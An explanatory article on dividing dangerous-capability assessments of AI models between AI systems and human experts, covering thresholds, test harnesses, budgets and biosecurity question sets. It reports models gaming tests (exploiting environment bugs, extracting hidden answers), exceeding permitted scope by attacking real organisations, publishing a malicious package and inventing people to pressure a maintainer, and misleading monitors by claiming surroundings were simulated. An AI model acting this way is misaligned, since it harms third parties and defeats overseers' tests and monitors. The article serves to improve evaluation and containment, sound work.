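# Dividing dangerous-capability assessment between AI systems and human experts

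## What a dangerous-capability assessment consists of and how the work can be split

A dangerous-capability assessment involves testing whether an AI model could help someone cause catastrophic harm and judging what the results mean. Developers of the most capable models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, carry one out before a major release. Much of the effort goes into two fields: biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. In both, knowledge that helps vaccine researchers or network defenders also helps attackers, so a developer cannot remove it without making the model worse at useful work.

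A dangerous-capability assessment involves two kinds of work. The infrastructure work is building test software, formatting questions, organising trials, analysing scores and writing up the results. The hazard judgement is deciding whether what the model produced would really help a person do serious harm. This judgement takes a specialist, such as a virologist or a researcher who finds security flaws for a living. Few such people exist, and fewer still are vetted experts, meaning specialists approved to see hazardous material. The proposal is therefore to give the infrastructure work to AI systems and keep the vetted experts for the hazard judgement.

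### Why developers test, and what hangs on the result

General-purpose models pick up the ability to troubleshoot virology experiments from broad training on scientific text, without developers intending it, and developers learn how strong the ability is by testing. Developers now also have a legal reason to test. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework covers any risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident.

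Anthropic and OpenAI both define in advance the levels of capability that call for stronger protection. Anthropic has two for biology and chemistry, CB-1 and CB-2, currently defined in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has High and Critical levels, defined separately for each field.

| Threshold | A model reaches it if it can | What the developer then does |
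|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, known weapons capable of catastrophe | Filters on dangerous requests, controlled access for trusted users, security against theft of the model |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Stand in for the scarce specialists without whom a well-funded team could not develop a novel weapon | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses |
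| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Help a novice create a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 allowed | Safeguards against misuse before release, tighter security |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole engineering cycle with no human involved | No further development until adequate safeguards exist |
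| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or run novel attacks from a high-level goal | No further development until adequate safeguards exist |

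The detailed definition of a capability threshold determines what a test has to measure. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. It compares that team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. A quiz on virology facts provides very little evidence about whether a model meets this definition.

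Developers act before they have proof that a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic has "conservatively" treated a series of models as having CB-1 capabilities while conceding that it is hard to be fully confident either way, and OpenAI has likewise treated a threshold as met when it could not rule that out.

OpenAI's Astra model shows how much a verdict can disrupt a developer's plans. In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. At about the same time, it was dealing with a break-in by another of its unreleased models at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events as reasons for slowing down. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by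 trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it classified Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. It released Astra two days later with stricter isolation, wider monitoring and, as it had said beforehand, limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI also plans to revise the Preparedness Framework, so the framework's rows in the table may become outdated.

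### From threat model to release decision

An assessment starts from a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how they would do it and where they would get stuck. The threat model draws on specialists' knowledge of the field and is used to list the AI abilities that would make a difference. OpenAI, for instance, splits the creation of a biological threat into five stages and tests whether its models help with each.

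Writers then turn the list into items, each a question or task with a reference answer or scoring rule, using the threat model and their own experience. TroubleshootingBench, one of the sets in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), illustrates the labour involved. OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write down laboratory procedures that they had personally used and that nobody could find online. For each procedure, they wrote three questions, introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. Other experts reviewed the work. The finished set has 156 questions covering 52 procedures.

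Test items need an evaluation harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, runs it, and records and scores what it does. Engineers need the items and access to the model to build a working test environment. A short script is enough for a multiple-choice quiz, but for a hacking task they must build targets and isolate them from outside systems. The Hugging Face incident, which began with agents running a cyber evaluation, shows what can happen when that isolation fails.

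The runs use the harness and a version of the model, and they produce transcripts of everything the model wrote and did. The skill lies in elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, time and computing budget. OpenAI tries to approximate what a capable adversary could extract, so it uses the highest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. A version without refusal training is called a helpful-only model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, refusals tended to lower the results of red teaming and of the automated CB-1 tests. The company therefore took several of those scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which still refused occasionally. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound because someone may later find a better prompt or tool.

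Scoring applies the scoring rules to the transcripts and gives each answer a mark. A few lines of code can mark a multiple-choice test. Free-text answers need a human specialist or an autograder (an AI model or program that grades answers).

The statistical analysis uses the marks to estimate the model's ability, with a margin of error, and to compare it with a benchmark. This is usually an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same test. Twelve PhD scientists took TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as the level that should raise concern.

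In the next step, the hazard judgement, specialists review the scores, transcripts and testers' notes and decide whether the model would really help someone do serious harm. The decision is often close. As of September 2026, Anthropic's experts had not rated any model as equal to a world-leading specialist, but when Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 earlier that year, it said the judgement was much less clear than for previous models.

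A drafter turns all this into a report. OpenAI has an internal Capabilities Report, and both companies publish a system card at release. The report then goes to the people who decide. At OpenAI, it goes first to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study. If the model has crossed one, the group reviews the safeguards and recommends for or against release. The company's leadership then decides, overseen by a board committee.

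### Four kinds of evidence

Knowledge tests, which compare a model's answers with a key, are the easiest evidence to gather, but many of them are now too easy for models. On 350 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, the median specialist scores 22.1%, and every model OpenAI compared in April 2026 did better. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on Anthropic's version of the test. A low score on such a test is reassuring, but a high score shows only that the model knows a lot, not that it could carry a novice through a weapons project. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its governance framework, where some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but doing well on them doesn't by itself mean that it has.

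Agentic tasks come closer to real work, because the model has tools and must get through many steps on its own. Anthropic set Mythos 5.1 a problem in RNA sequence design and compared it with 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market in machine learning for biology. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 below Critical partly because the model could not produce working exploits of the highest severity for any of the hardened software projects in the test, even with large computing budgets. Agentic tasks can also become less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, and OpenAI was concerned that the answers had leaked into training data, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities.

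In red teaming, people play a malicious user and probe the model in open-ended conversation, without an answer key, looking for whatever help it will give. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assembled experts in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity, along with non-experts, and had them develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate the result. This method can reveal dangers that question writers did not think of, but it takes up the time of scarce specialists, and with only a few raters, one person's opinion can change the outcome a good deal.

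Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. An uplift trial measures this by giving the model to one group of participants and withholding it from another. These trials provide the most direct evidence for judging a model against the thresholds, but they are slow and expensive. Anthropic listed two in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, but it may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier, on the grounds that the results would be unlikely to change the assessment.

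### The proposed division and the worry about it

AI systems and experts can divide the work because many steps take skill but not expertise in weapons. These include setting up an isolated test network, converting 156 questions into a file format, rerunning failed jobs, scheduling trial participants and computing confidence intervals. Current AI models are also best at software engineering and data analysis. New models are released faster than they used to be, and reformatting spreadsheets takes up time that virologists could spend deciding whether a model is dangerous.

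OpenAI already divides the evidence in a similar way. It runs automated "Scalable Evaluations" on every model the framework covers and reserves "Deep Dives", such as expert red teaming and laboratory studies, for checking what the automated results mean. OpenAI says it does this because of the pace of releases. TroubleshootingBench shows how automated tests save expert time. Experts wrote and reviewed the procedures and questions and sat the test, and OpenAI can now run it on each new model without asking them again, until models reach the top of the scale or the questions leak.

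The objection is that supporting work can contain hidden judgements of hazard, and some of the evidence for this comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic still reports a SecureBio test in which a model designs DNA fragments and a program scores them, but it intends to drop the test. It found that the scoring can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would never function. Whoever wrote the scoring rules was making a biological judgement, even if it didn't look like one. A threshold in an analysis plan can also contain a judgement of hazard. OpenAI proposes 50% correct as the level of concern on a protein-binding test, reasoning that a project with many steps becomes feasible only when each step succeeds fairly often. A statistician could not have derived that view of what holds weapons projects back from the data.

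Software changes also matter. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, Claude Opus 5 went from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 from 56% to 59%, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and both models stayed well above the expert average of 22.1%. Shifts of this size could change an assessment's conclusion if a score were near a threshold.

Anthropic's scaling policy warns that if AI systems come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, they may also be able to manipulate the evidence, and that such analyses should then meet a very high standard of proof. For now, this risk is a reason to keep AI work subject to checks that the AI cannot alter, but not a good reason to have virologists write test scripts.

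### Four tests for handing over a step

The objection does not defeat the proposal, but each step assigned to an AI needs its own justification, and calling the step "infrastructure" is not enough. Four questions can determine who should do most steps. They are a working guide, not any developer's official standard.

1. Can someone without domain expertise check the output? An engineer can confirm that a harness records every command and stops on time, and a statistician can recompute a confidence interval. Neither can tell whether a free-text answer about a failed cell culture is right. Where only a specialist can check the work, handing it to AI may just move the specialist's hours from doing to checking.

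2. How much hazardous knowledge does the step require or expose? Analysing a column of marks reveals almost nothing. Writing items for a weapons-related test requires the dangerous material itself, and an AI system that helps with it needs access to that material and must be willing to work on it. Developers train and filter their public models to refuse much of this, so the helper might have to be a model with relaxed safeguards, which then needs guarding in its turn.

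3. What does an unnoticed error do? Errors that stop the program are harmless, since somebody fixes them. The dangerous ones produce a plausible number. A broken tool that makes a model fail its tasks looks just like a model that lacks the ability, and the developer may then release it without the protections it needs. An error in the other direction costs delay and some wasted expert time, which is bad but recoverable.

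4. How many expert hours does the step take? Automating the scheduling of a trial frees a coordinator, which saves money but does nothing for the shortage of virologists unless virologists were doing the scheduling. Grading hundreds of free-text answers does use up specialists, and so does writing items. Those are also the steps that come off worst on the first two questions, so the largest savings sit where a handover is hardest to check.

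## Building and running the test environments

Building and running a harness takes a lot of engineering and almost no virology, so it is an obvious place to start handing work to AI. A few settings need more care because they affect how capable a model looks or what it can reach. In 2026, a wrong network setting let models break into real companies' systems during tests.

### What the harness does

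A run starts when the harness loads an item, which consists of the instructions, any accompanying files and the scoring rule. The harness then starts a sandbox, a disposable isolated machine, and gives the model its tools there, such as a command line or a web browser. In OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, where the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the sandbox is a Linux machine with common hacking tools.

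After that, the model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the process repeats in a loop. Engineers call the code that runs this loop a scaffold. The simplest common scaffold, ReAct, does nothing more than this. Another, Triframe, adds work before each step. One copy of the model suggests a strategy, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The harness then executes the top-rated action.

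The harness counts the minutes or tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) the model has used, and ends the run when the budget runs out. It also records every prompt, reply, command and result in a transcript.

The last step is scoring, which for a capture-the-flag task only requires comparing two strings. Harder tasks need evidence that the model cannot fake. In its most open-ended test of vulnerability research, OpenAI keeps the proof in a channel that only the verifier controls and treats a crash in the target program as a lead that still needs confirming.

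Evaluators rarely write all of this from scratch. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes Inspect, an open-source framework that supplies the common parts. A team using it mainly has to write the task and the scorer.

### The parts AI can write and run

METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, runs its tests on Inspect and has described a typical job (METR, 2026). A researcher there wanted to know whether Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, would get more out of a model than METR's own simple scaffolds. Most of the work was adapting existing wrappers for the two agents, which included adding messages that showed the model its remaining token budget and retries for requests that timed out. After the runs, the researcher read transcripts from tasks where the new scaffolds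 had done far worse than the old ones. METR's scoring code had caused some of the failures by rejecting correct answers that contained stray spaces or line breaks. A language model also scanned every run for cheating, and the researcher reviewed the runs it flagged.

Current coding agents seem able to do most of the work in that account, apart from deciding what to compare. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* provides some direct evidence. In one of its tests, an agent gets a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and has to rebuild the tool. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the published performance on average. This is encouraging, because rebuilding a research tool from a paper is probably harder than fitting a benchmark into Inspect. But a harness with a similar shortfall could understate a model's ability without crashing.

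Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes AI checking on a much larger scale. The company uses automated review on its training environments, which, like test environments, have a task, a sandbox and a scorer. In April 2026 it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for problems including broken tasks and misconfiguration. It also has its models attack the company's sandboxes to find weaknesses. Neither METR nor Anthropic says how much of the code in these accounts a model wrote, so the evidence is better for AI running and checking harnesses than for AI writing them.

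Evaluators need more engineering labour. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, because it had trouble porting the rest. METR warns that, for lack of capacity, it may be late to add new models to its running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, or may skip them. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest tasks, but could not put an upper limit on the model's ability without developing more "hard, production-ready tasks". An AI system that ported the six missing CVE-Bench challenges, or got METR's next tasks into working order, would add evidence without taking up virologists' time.

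Harness work is also easy to check, because the right answer is often known in advance. Before any model runs, an engineer can feed in a reference solution, which should get full marks, and an empty submission, which should get zero. A script can try to reach a forbidden address or run past the time limit, and the harness should stop it. The engineer can also seed faults, by deleting a tool or corrupting an answer key, to see whether the checks catch them. Seeding faults matters more when an AI agent wrote both the harness and its tests, since the same misunderstanding can end up in both. A few reference answers in slightly different formats would have exposed METR's whitespace bug.

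None of this exposes the coding agent to hazardous material. It can build and debug the harness with harmless dummy questions, and someone with the right approval can swap in the real ones afterwards.

### Budgets, scaffolds and what counts as success

A harness can pass all these checks and still give a misleading result, because some of its settings have no correct value to test against. The token budget is the clearest example. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares results on the same tasks with small and very large budgets. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks could be solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. No model with less than 30 million tokens could complete one simulated network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

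AISI also estimated the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. The tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and the resulting failures look the same as inability. On a set of health questions, however, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

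Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on an RNA task from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. Dyno supplies a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an unnamed experiment. The participant predicts the scores of other sequences, then designs new ones to score as high as possible. Dyno, which began testing people on the task in 2018, told the 57 human participants to spend no more than two to three hours. Anthropic gave each model two hours of tool use, a GPU and one million tokens, and ran eight attempts. Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of the humans on design and the 90th on prediction, and one of its attempts beat the best human on prediction.

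Outside reviewers of the published evidence suspected that the model could have done better. They priced a million tokens at $50 and a researcher's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had roughly 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The estimate is rough, since at those prices two to three hours of a researcher's time costs $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times the $50 token bill, not counting the model's GPU. But the objection is consistent with AISI's results, in which an agent needs millions of tokens to do an hour of human work, although AISI has checked that relationship only for software and cyber tasks. The reviewers still agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, and they worried more that the verdict rests on so few experts.

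Anthropic also ran a version with a larger budget of 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But each model in that version also received eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the larger budget.

The disagreement is about what the test is for. If the aim is to find out whether a model matches a strong job candidate, giving both sides about two hours is reasonable. But a weapons programme as well funded as the one in the CB-2 threshold would be unlikely to stop at $50 of tokens. Someone who understands the threat has to decide which comparison matters, because a coding agent can't settle that by getting the software to run.

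Scaffolds have made less difference to scores than budgets have. A METR researcher found that with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamples, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the estimate, though AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones.

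Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models through three open-source scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but the tokens used per solved task differed up to 40-fold. Under a tight token cap, a less efficient scaffold could therefore run out of tokens on tasks that a more efficient one would finish.

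The scaffold seems to matter even less on question-and-answer tests. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without Codex scored about 54% on its virology test, 60% on its molecular biology test and 68% on World-Class Bio, which tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. OpenAI lists SecureBio's best scores in any reported configuration as 53.5%, 60.0% and 68.3%, so Codex appears to have added nothing. When OpenAI ran the virology questions with its own set-up, the model scored 55.5%.

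The largest change in a result came from deciding how to count cheating. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June on software tasks to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, more than the tasks can reliably measure. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

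METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Better engineering can fix part of the problem, and AI agents could look for exploitable bugs before the real run. Deciding how to treat the runs that still involve cheating requires judgement, because a model that can find a bug in the test environment has shown some ability, but not the one the task was meant to measure.

Evaluators can at least disclose these choices. AISI now tests at several budgets and reports how the score changes. SecureBio publishes the frameworks, scaffolds, tools and settings behind each of its assessments, except for sensitive details. AI can run the extra configurations, so this kind of reporting takes much less effort than it used to.

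### The containment failures of 2026

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own cyber evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, reported three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs where Claude could have had internet access.

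All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises run with Irregular, an outside company that builds cyber tests. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The model attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it recognised that the target was real.

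The machines started, the model had its tools and the runs finished, so the harness showed no sign of a problem. The error was visible only in the transcripts and network logs, and for most evaluations Anthropic had been running automated reviews on just a sample of transcripts after the fact. The two affected organisations that it had managed to reach by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

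Using an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts made Anthropic's search fast, but the agent missed some. Anthropic started the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had found the three incidents by the next. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

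For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic then ran a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. Recovering the known incidents served as a known-answer check, which makes this second search more believable than the first. But four cases from a single partner's environments are a small test of whether the search would catch a different kind of incident.

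A similar failure at AISI had a different cause. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

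AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour. The evaluation itself had no live monitoring. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without leaving the permitted scope.

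### What changed afterwards

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and restarted them with new rules, which it says it also follows internally. Sandboxes have no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation. Before the runs, the model tries to break out of the sandbox under close human supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox. Testers also confirm that the task can be solved as set, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for other routes. The prompt lists what is in scope and phrases the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts about the environment, which may be false. A monitor watches each run live, ends it if the model goes out of scope and alerts a person. AISI is making similar changes, and its staff must now justify internet access case by case.

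AI does much of the work under these rules, including the attempted break-out and the live monitoring. AI has a mixed record as a monitor. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true.

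Human reviewers also make mistakes. In Anthropic's training environments, they dismissed some correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use too long. A reviewer who sees too many warnings will start dismissing them without checking properly, so using AI for detection shifts some of the work to the people who review its warnings.

Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents. METR gets wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and can talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. In October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began to receive employee-like access as part of a broader arrangement for outside evaluation.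 METR (2026) reported at the end of August that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### What AI can own and what needs a signature

| Part of the harness | What AI can do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Loading items, starting machines, installing tools | Write and run it | Spot-check with reference solutions and seeded faults |
| Logging | Write it and test that nothing is missing | Keep the logs where the tested model cannot change them |
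| Scoring against exact answers | Write it and look for loopholes | Decide how to count runs that involve cheating |
| Token, time and money budgets | Run the test at many budgets | Set the top budget to match the attacker in the threat model |
| Scope of permitted targets and actions | Draft it and check each run against it | Approve it before the first run |
| Network isolation | Build it, attack it and monitor it | Sign off for each evaluation, and answer the alarms |

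The first two rows account for most of the code and hours. An engineer can approve that work in bulk, and mistakes in it usually require only a rerun. Budgets need input from someone who knows the threat. For a biology test, that means a short conversation with a biosecurity specialist about how much money and time a plausible attacker would have. Scope and isolation need a security engineer because a mistake there can harm people who never agreed to take part in a test.

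The model under test should preferably not build or monitor its own harness, though a supervised break-out attempt is a reasonable exception.

A signature alone would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because both companies believed the machines were offline, and in July either would probably have signed a form saying so. The person signing needs a fresh test result from the machines used in that evaluation, showing that a script inside the sandbox tried to reach the internet and failed.

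## Writing and preparing the test questions

Good test questions are harder to get than good code for running them. Someone has to supply the answer to each question before it can be used, and only a few people in the world could do so for the most useful virology questions.

### From an expert's problem to a finished item

A test question starts with a specialist who has encountered a problem and knows how it turned out. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that scientists submitted more than 100 procedures for TroubleshootingBench and OpenAI kept 52 of them. The questions focus on physical steps, such as breaking up a tissue sample, that people learn at the bench and seldom write down. AI is a poor source of such questions because it learned mostly from text. All 750 tasks in OpenAI's broader test of life science research, *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and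 colleagues), also came from experts.

Someone then has to put the problem into a standard form. The records in *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models reveal dangerous biomedical details, are typical. Codes identify the risk area, scenario and wording, so an analyst can group results without reading the prompts, and some fields can hold a redacted text instead of the original. AI does this clerical work well, and the work doesn't require knowledge of biology. A script can check the result by counting records and comparing the text before and after formatting.

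Removing ambiguity takes more knowledge. Contributors to *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test that many research groups wrote together, revised most items at least once or twice for clarity and format. The organisers also wanted specialists from other groups to review every item, but they started testing models before that review was complete. Language models can do part of this work by spotting missing units, undefined abbreviations and sentences with two readings. They are less reliable at noticing that a second answer is also correct, because that depends on what happens in a real laboratory. Specialists get this wrong too. Seth Donoughe, in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a farewell post as head of SecureBio's AI group, reports that scientists overestimate how much they agree, even on topics that seem uncontroversial. An AI system could argue the best case for each supposedly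 wrong answer, and a second specialist would then need to check only the cases that seem plausible.

A model can pick the right option in a multiple-choice question without knowing any biology, because that option is often the longest or the most carefully worded. An evaluator can test for this by showing the model the options without the question. If it still scores above chance, the wording reveals the answer.

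Software also easily finds near-identical questions by measuring text similarity. It does worse with pairs that look different but test the same knowledge, or that look alike but have different answers. Someone who knows the subject should review those pairs.

Answers to test questions can leak online, where a model with a browser can find them during the test, or into the training data, which an outside evaluator usually can't inspect. To keep models from finding solutions to its hacking challenges online, OpenAI had o3 search for every website that carried them, repeated the search until the list looked complete, and blocked those sites along with most pages that mentioned a challenge by name. OpenAI saw no cheating through the browser afterwards. Evaluators can also cause a leak while checking for one, if they paste an unpublished question into a public search engine.

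Testing a model on variants of a question shows whether its success depends on one phrasing. AI can usually reword a question safely. Changing the question's facts is riskier, because a different temperature or cell type in a troubleshooting question may change the correct diagnosis and make the answer key wrong without anyone noticing.

The scoring rule comes last. For its long-form questions on biological threats, OpenAI designed the rubrics (lists of what a good answer contains) with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous agents in national security work. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company compared a model's grades with those of a trusted biosecurity expert and adjusted the rubric after the expert's comments. AI can turn a specialist's rough notes into a tidy rubric, but deciding which points matter to an attacker and how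 much each one counts is a hazard judgement. Whether a grader applies the rubric correctly is a separate problem.

### Three biosecurity test sets

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test with support from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Bryce Cai, 2025) explains that each question describes a laboratory problem and asks which factors matter. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures practical skill that an attacker would need without asking about an attack.

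The specialists may have scored only about 22% because the questions are very hard or because virologists disagree with some of the official answers. Disagreement is probably not the main cause, since models without access to the answer key now score above 50%, which they would be unlikely to do if the key consisted of personal opinions. Disagreement could still account for some of the marks the specialists lost.

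How an evaluator prepares this test also affects what a score means. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a new language model, counts 279 questions in the full set, while OpenAI's version has 350. Of the 279, 172 need images, so Beam's developers used only the other 107. Experts score 21.1% on that subset, close to their result on the whole test, but Beam's score is still not directly comparable with another model's score on the full set. An AI assistant could easily drop the image questions while tidying a file, and it would need instructions to report the change.

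ABC-Bench (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), also from SecureBio, tests what agents can do with tools. In one of its three tasks, an agent designs DNA fragments that will join into a longer sequence. In another, it must also keep the fragments from triggering the safety screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. In the third, it writes code for a laboratory robot to join DNA fragments. A program scores each submission against fixed criteria, and a task comes in up to ten versions that differ in their prompts or in small details.

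To get a human baseline, the team hired biologists with a PhD or similar experience, at least one year of molecular biology or cloning work and two years of Python. They worked without AI for up to five hours per task and spent 175 hours in all. Their average scores were 33% on fragment design, 22% on avoiding the screening and 20% on the robot task. Every model scored higher than the median person on every task.

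That comparison somewhat favours the models. Participants were paid $200 per completed task, or about $40 an hour if they used the full time, and all three tasks involved programming. SecureBio says in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* that differences in motivation and coding ability probably explain much of the spread between individuals. It suggests that the screening task may be more relevant to biosecurity, since it depends most on biological creativity and people were most competitive with the models on it.

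The team also tested the robot task in a laboratory, using harmless DNA from a commercial kit. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the scripts, and a human assistant passed back any error messages but changed nothing. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced the right DNA. The model did better than in simulation, probably because it did not always check its own work there, whereas the laboratory assistant kept running each script until the errors were gone. An item can therefore understate what a model would achieve with a patient person's help, and the scoring program alone would not have shown this.

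People decided what ABC-Bench measures, including which steps toward a dangerous sequence to test and what counts as a working result. Even a careful team can get these choices wrong, since the DNA test that Anthropic plans to drop appears to come from ABC-Bench.

The biothreat benchmark papers of December 2025 give the fullest account of the filtering. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, started from the attacker's whole project, so far only for bacterial weapons. Ten biosecurity experts helped divide it into nine categories and 27 elements, then listed 117 tasks that an attacker would have to complete or would benefit from. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical training in biology wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. The team included non-experts because many real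 attackers would be novices, and novices ask different questions.

Researchers then cut the list to 1,361 questions. They dropped questions that were incomprehensible or easy to answer without AI, merged those that meant the same thing, and set aside general questions about terrorism and ones too specific to use at that stage. Most of this is sorting, and a current model could probably do a good first pass. Replacing the non-experts with a model looks harder, since a model trained on the textbooks may not get stuck where a beginner does.

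*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes the next stage. The team gathered more than 7,000 candidate prompts from web-based writing, red teaming and existing test sets. They then removed duplicates, tested whether each prompt could reveal uplift and checked quality, which left 1,010. A prompt passed the uplift test if ordinary searching could not easily answer it, because the information was not online, the question needed analysis as well as searching, finding everything would take hours, or the search might return something inaccurate. An AI agent with a search engine could check the first three conditions fairly well by trying to answer the prompt, but recognising an inaccurate result requires someone who knows the correct one.

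The finished prompts have no answer key. This makes the set less dangerous if it leaks and stops models from training on the answers, but experts then have to rate each model's answers. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run in which 15 specialists rated 942 answers from a single model. Each specialist rated 200 to 400 answers on five scales, so the group produced between 3,000 and 6,000 ratings on each scale. The next model would need the same work again, unlike with TroubleshootingBench, whose experts also wrote down the answers.

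### What AI-built test sets show

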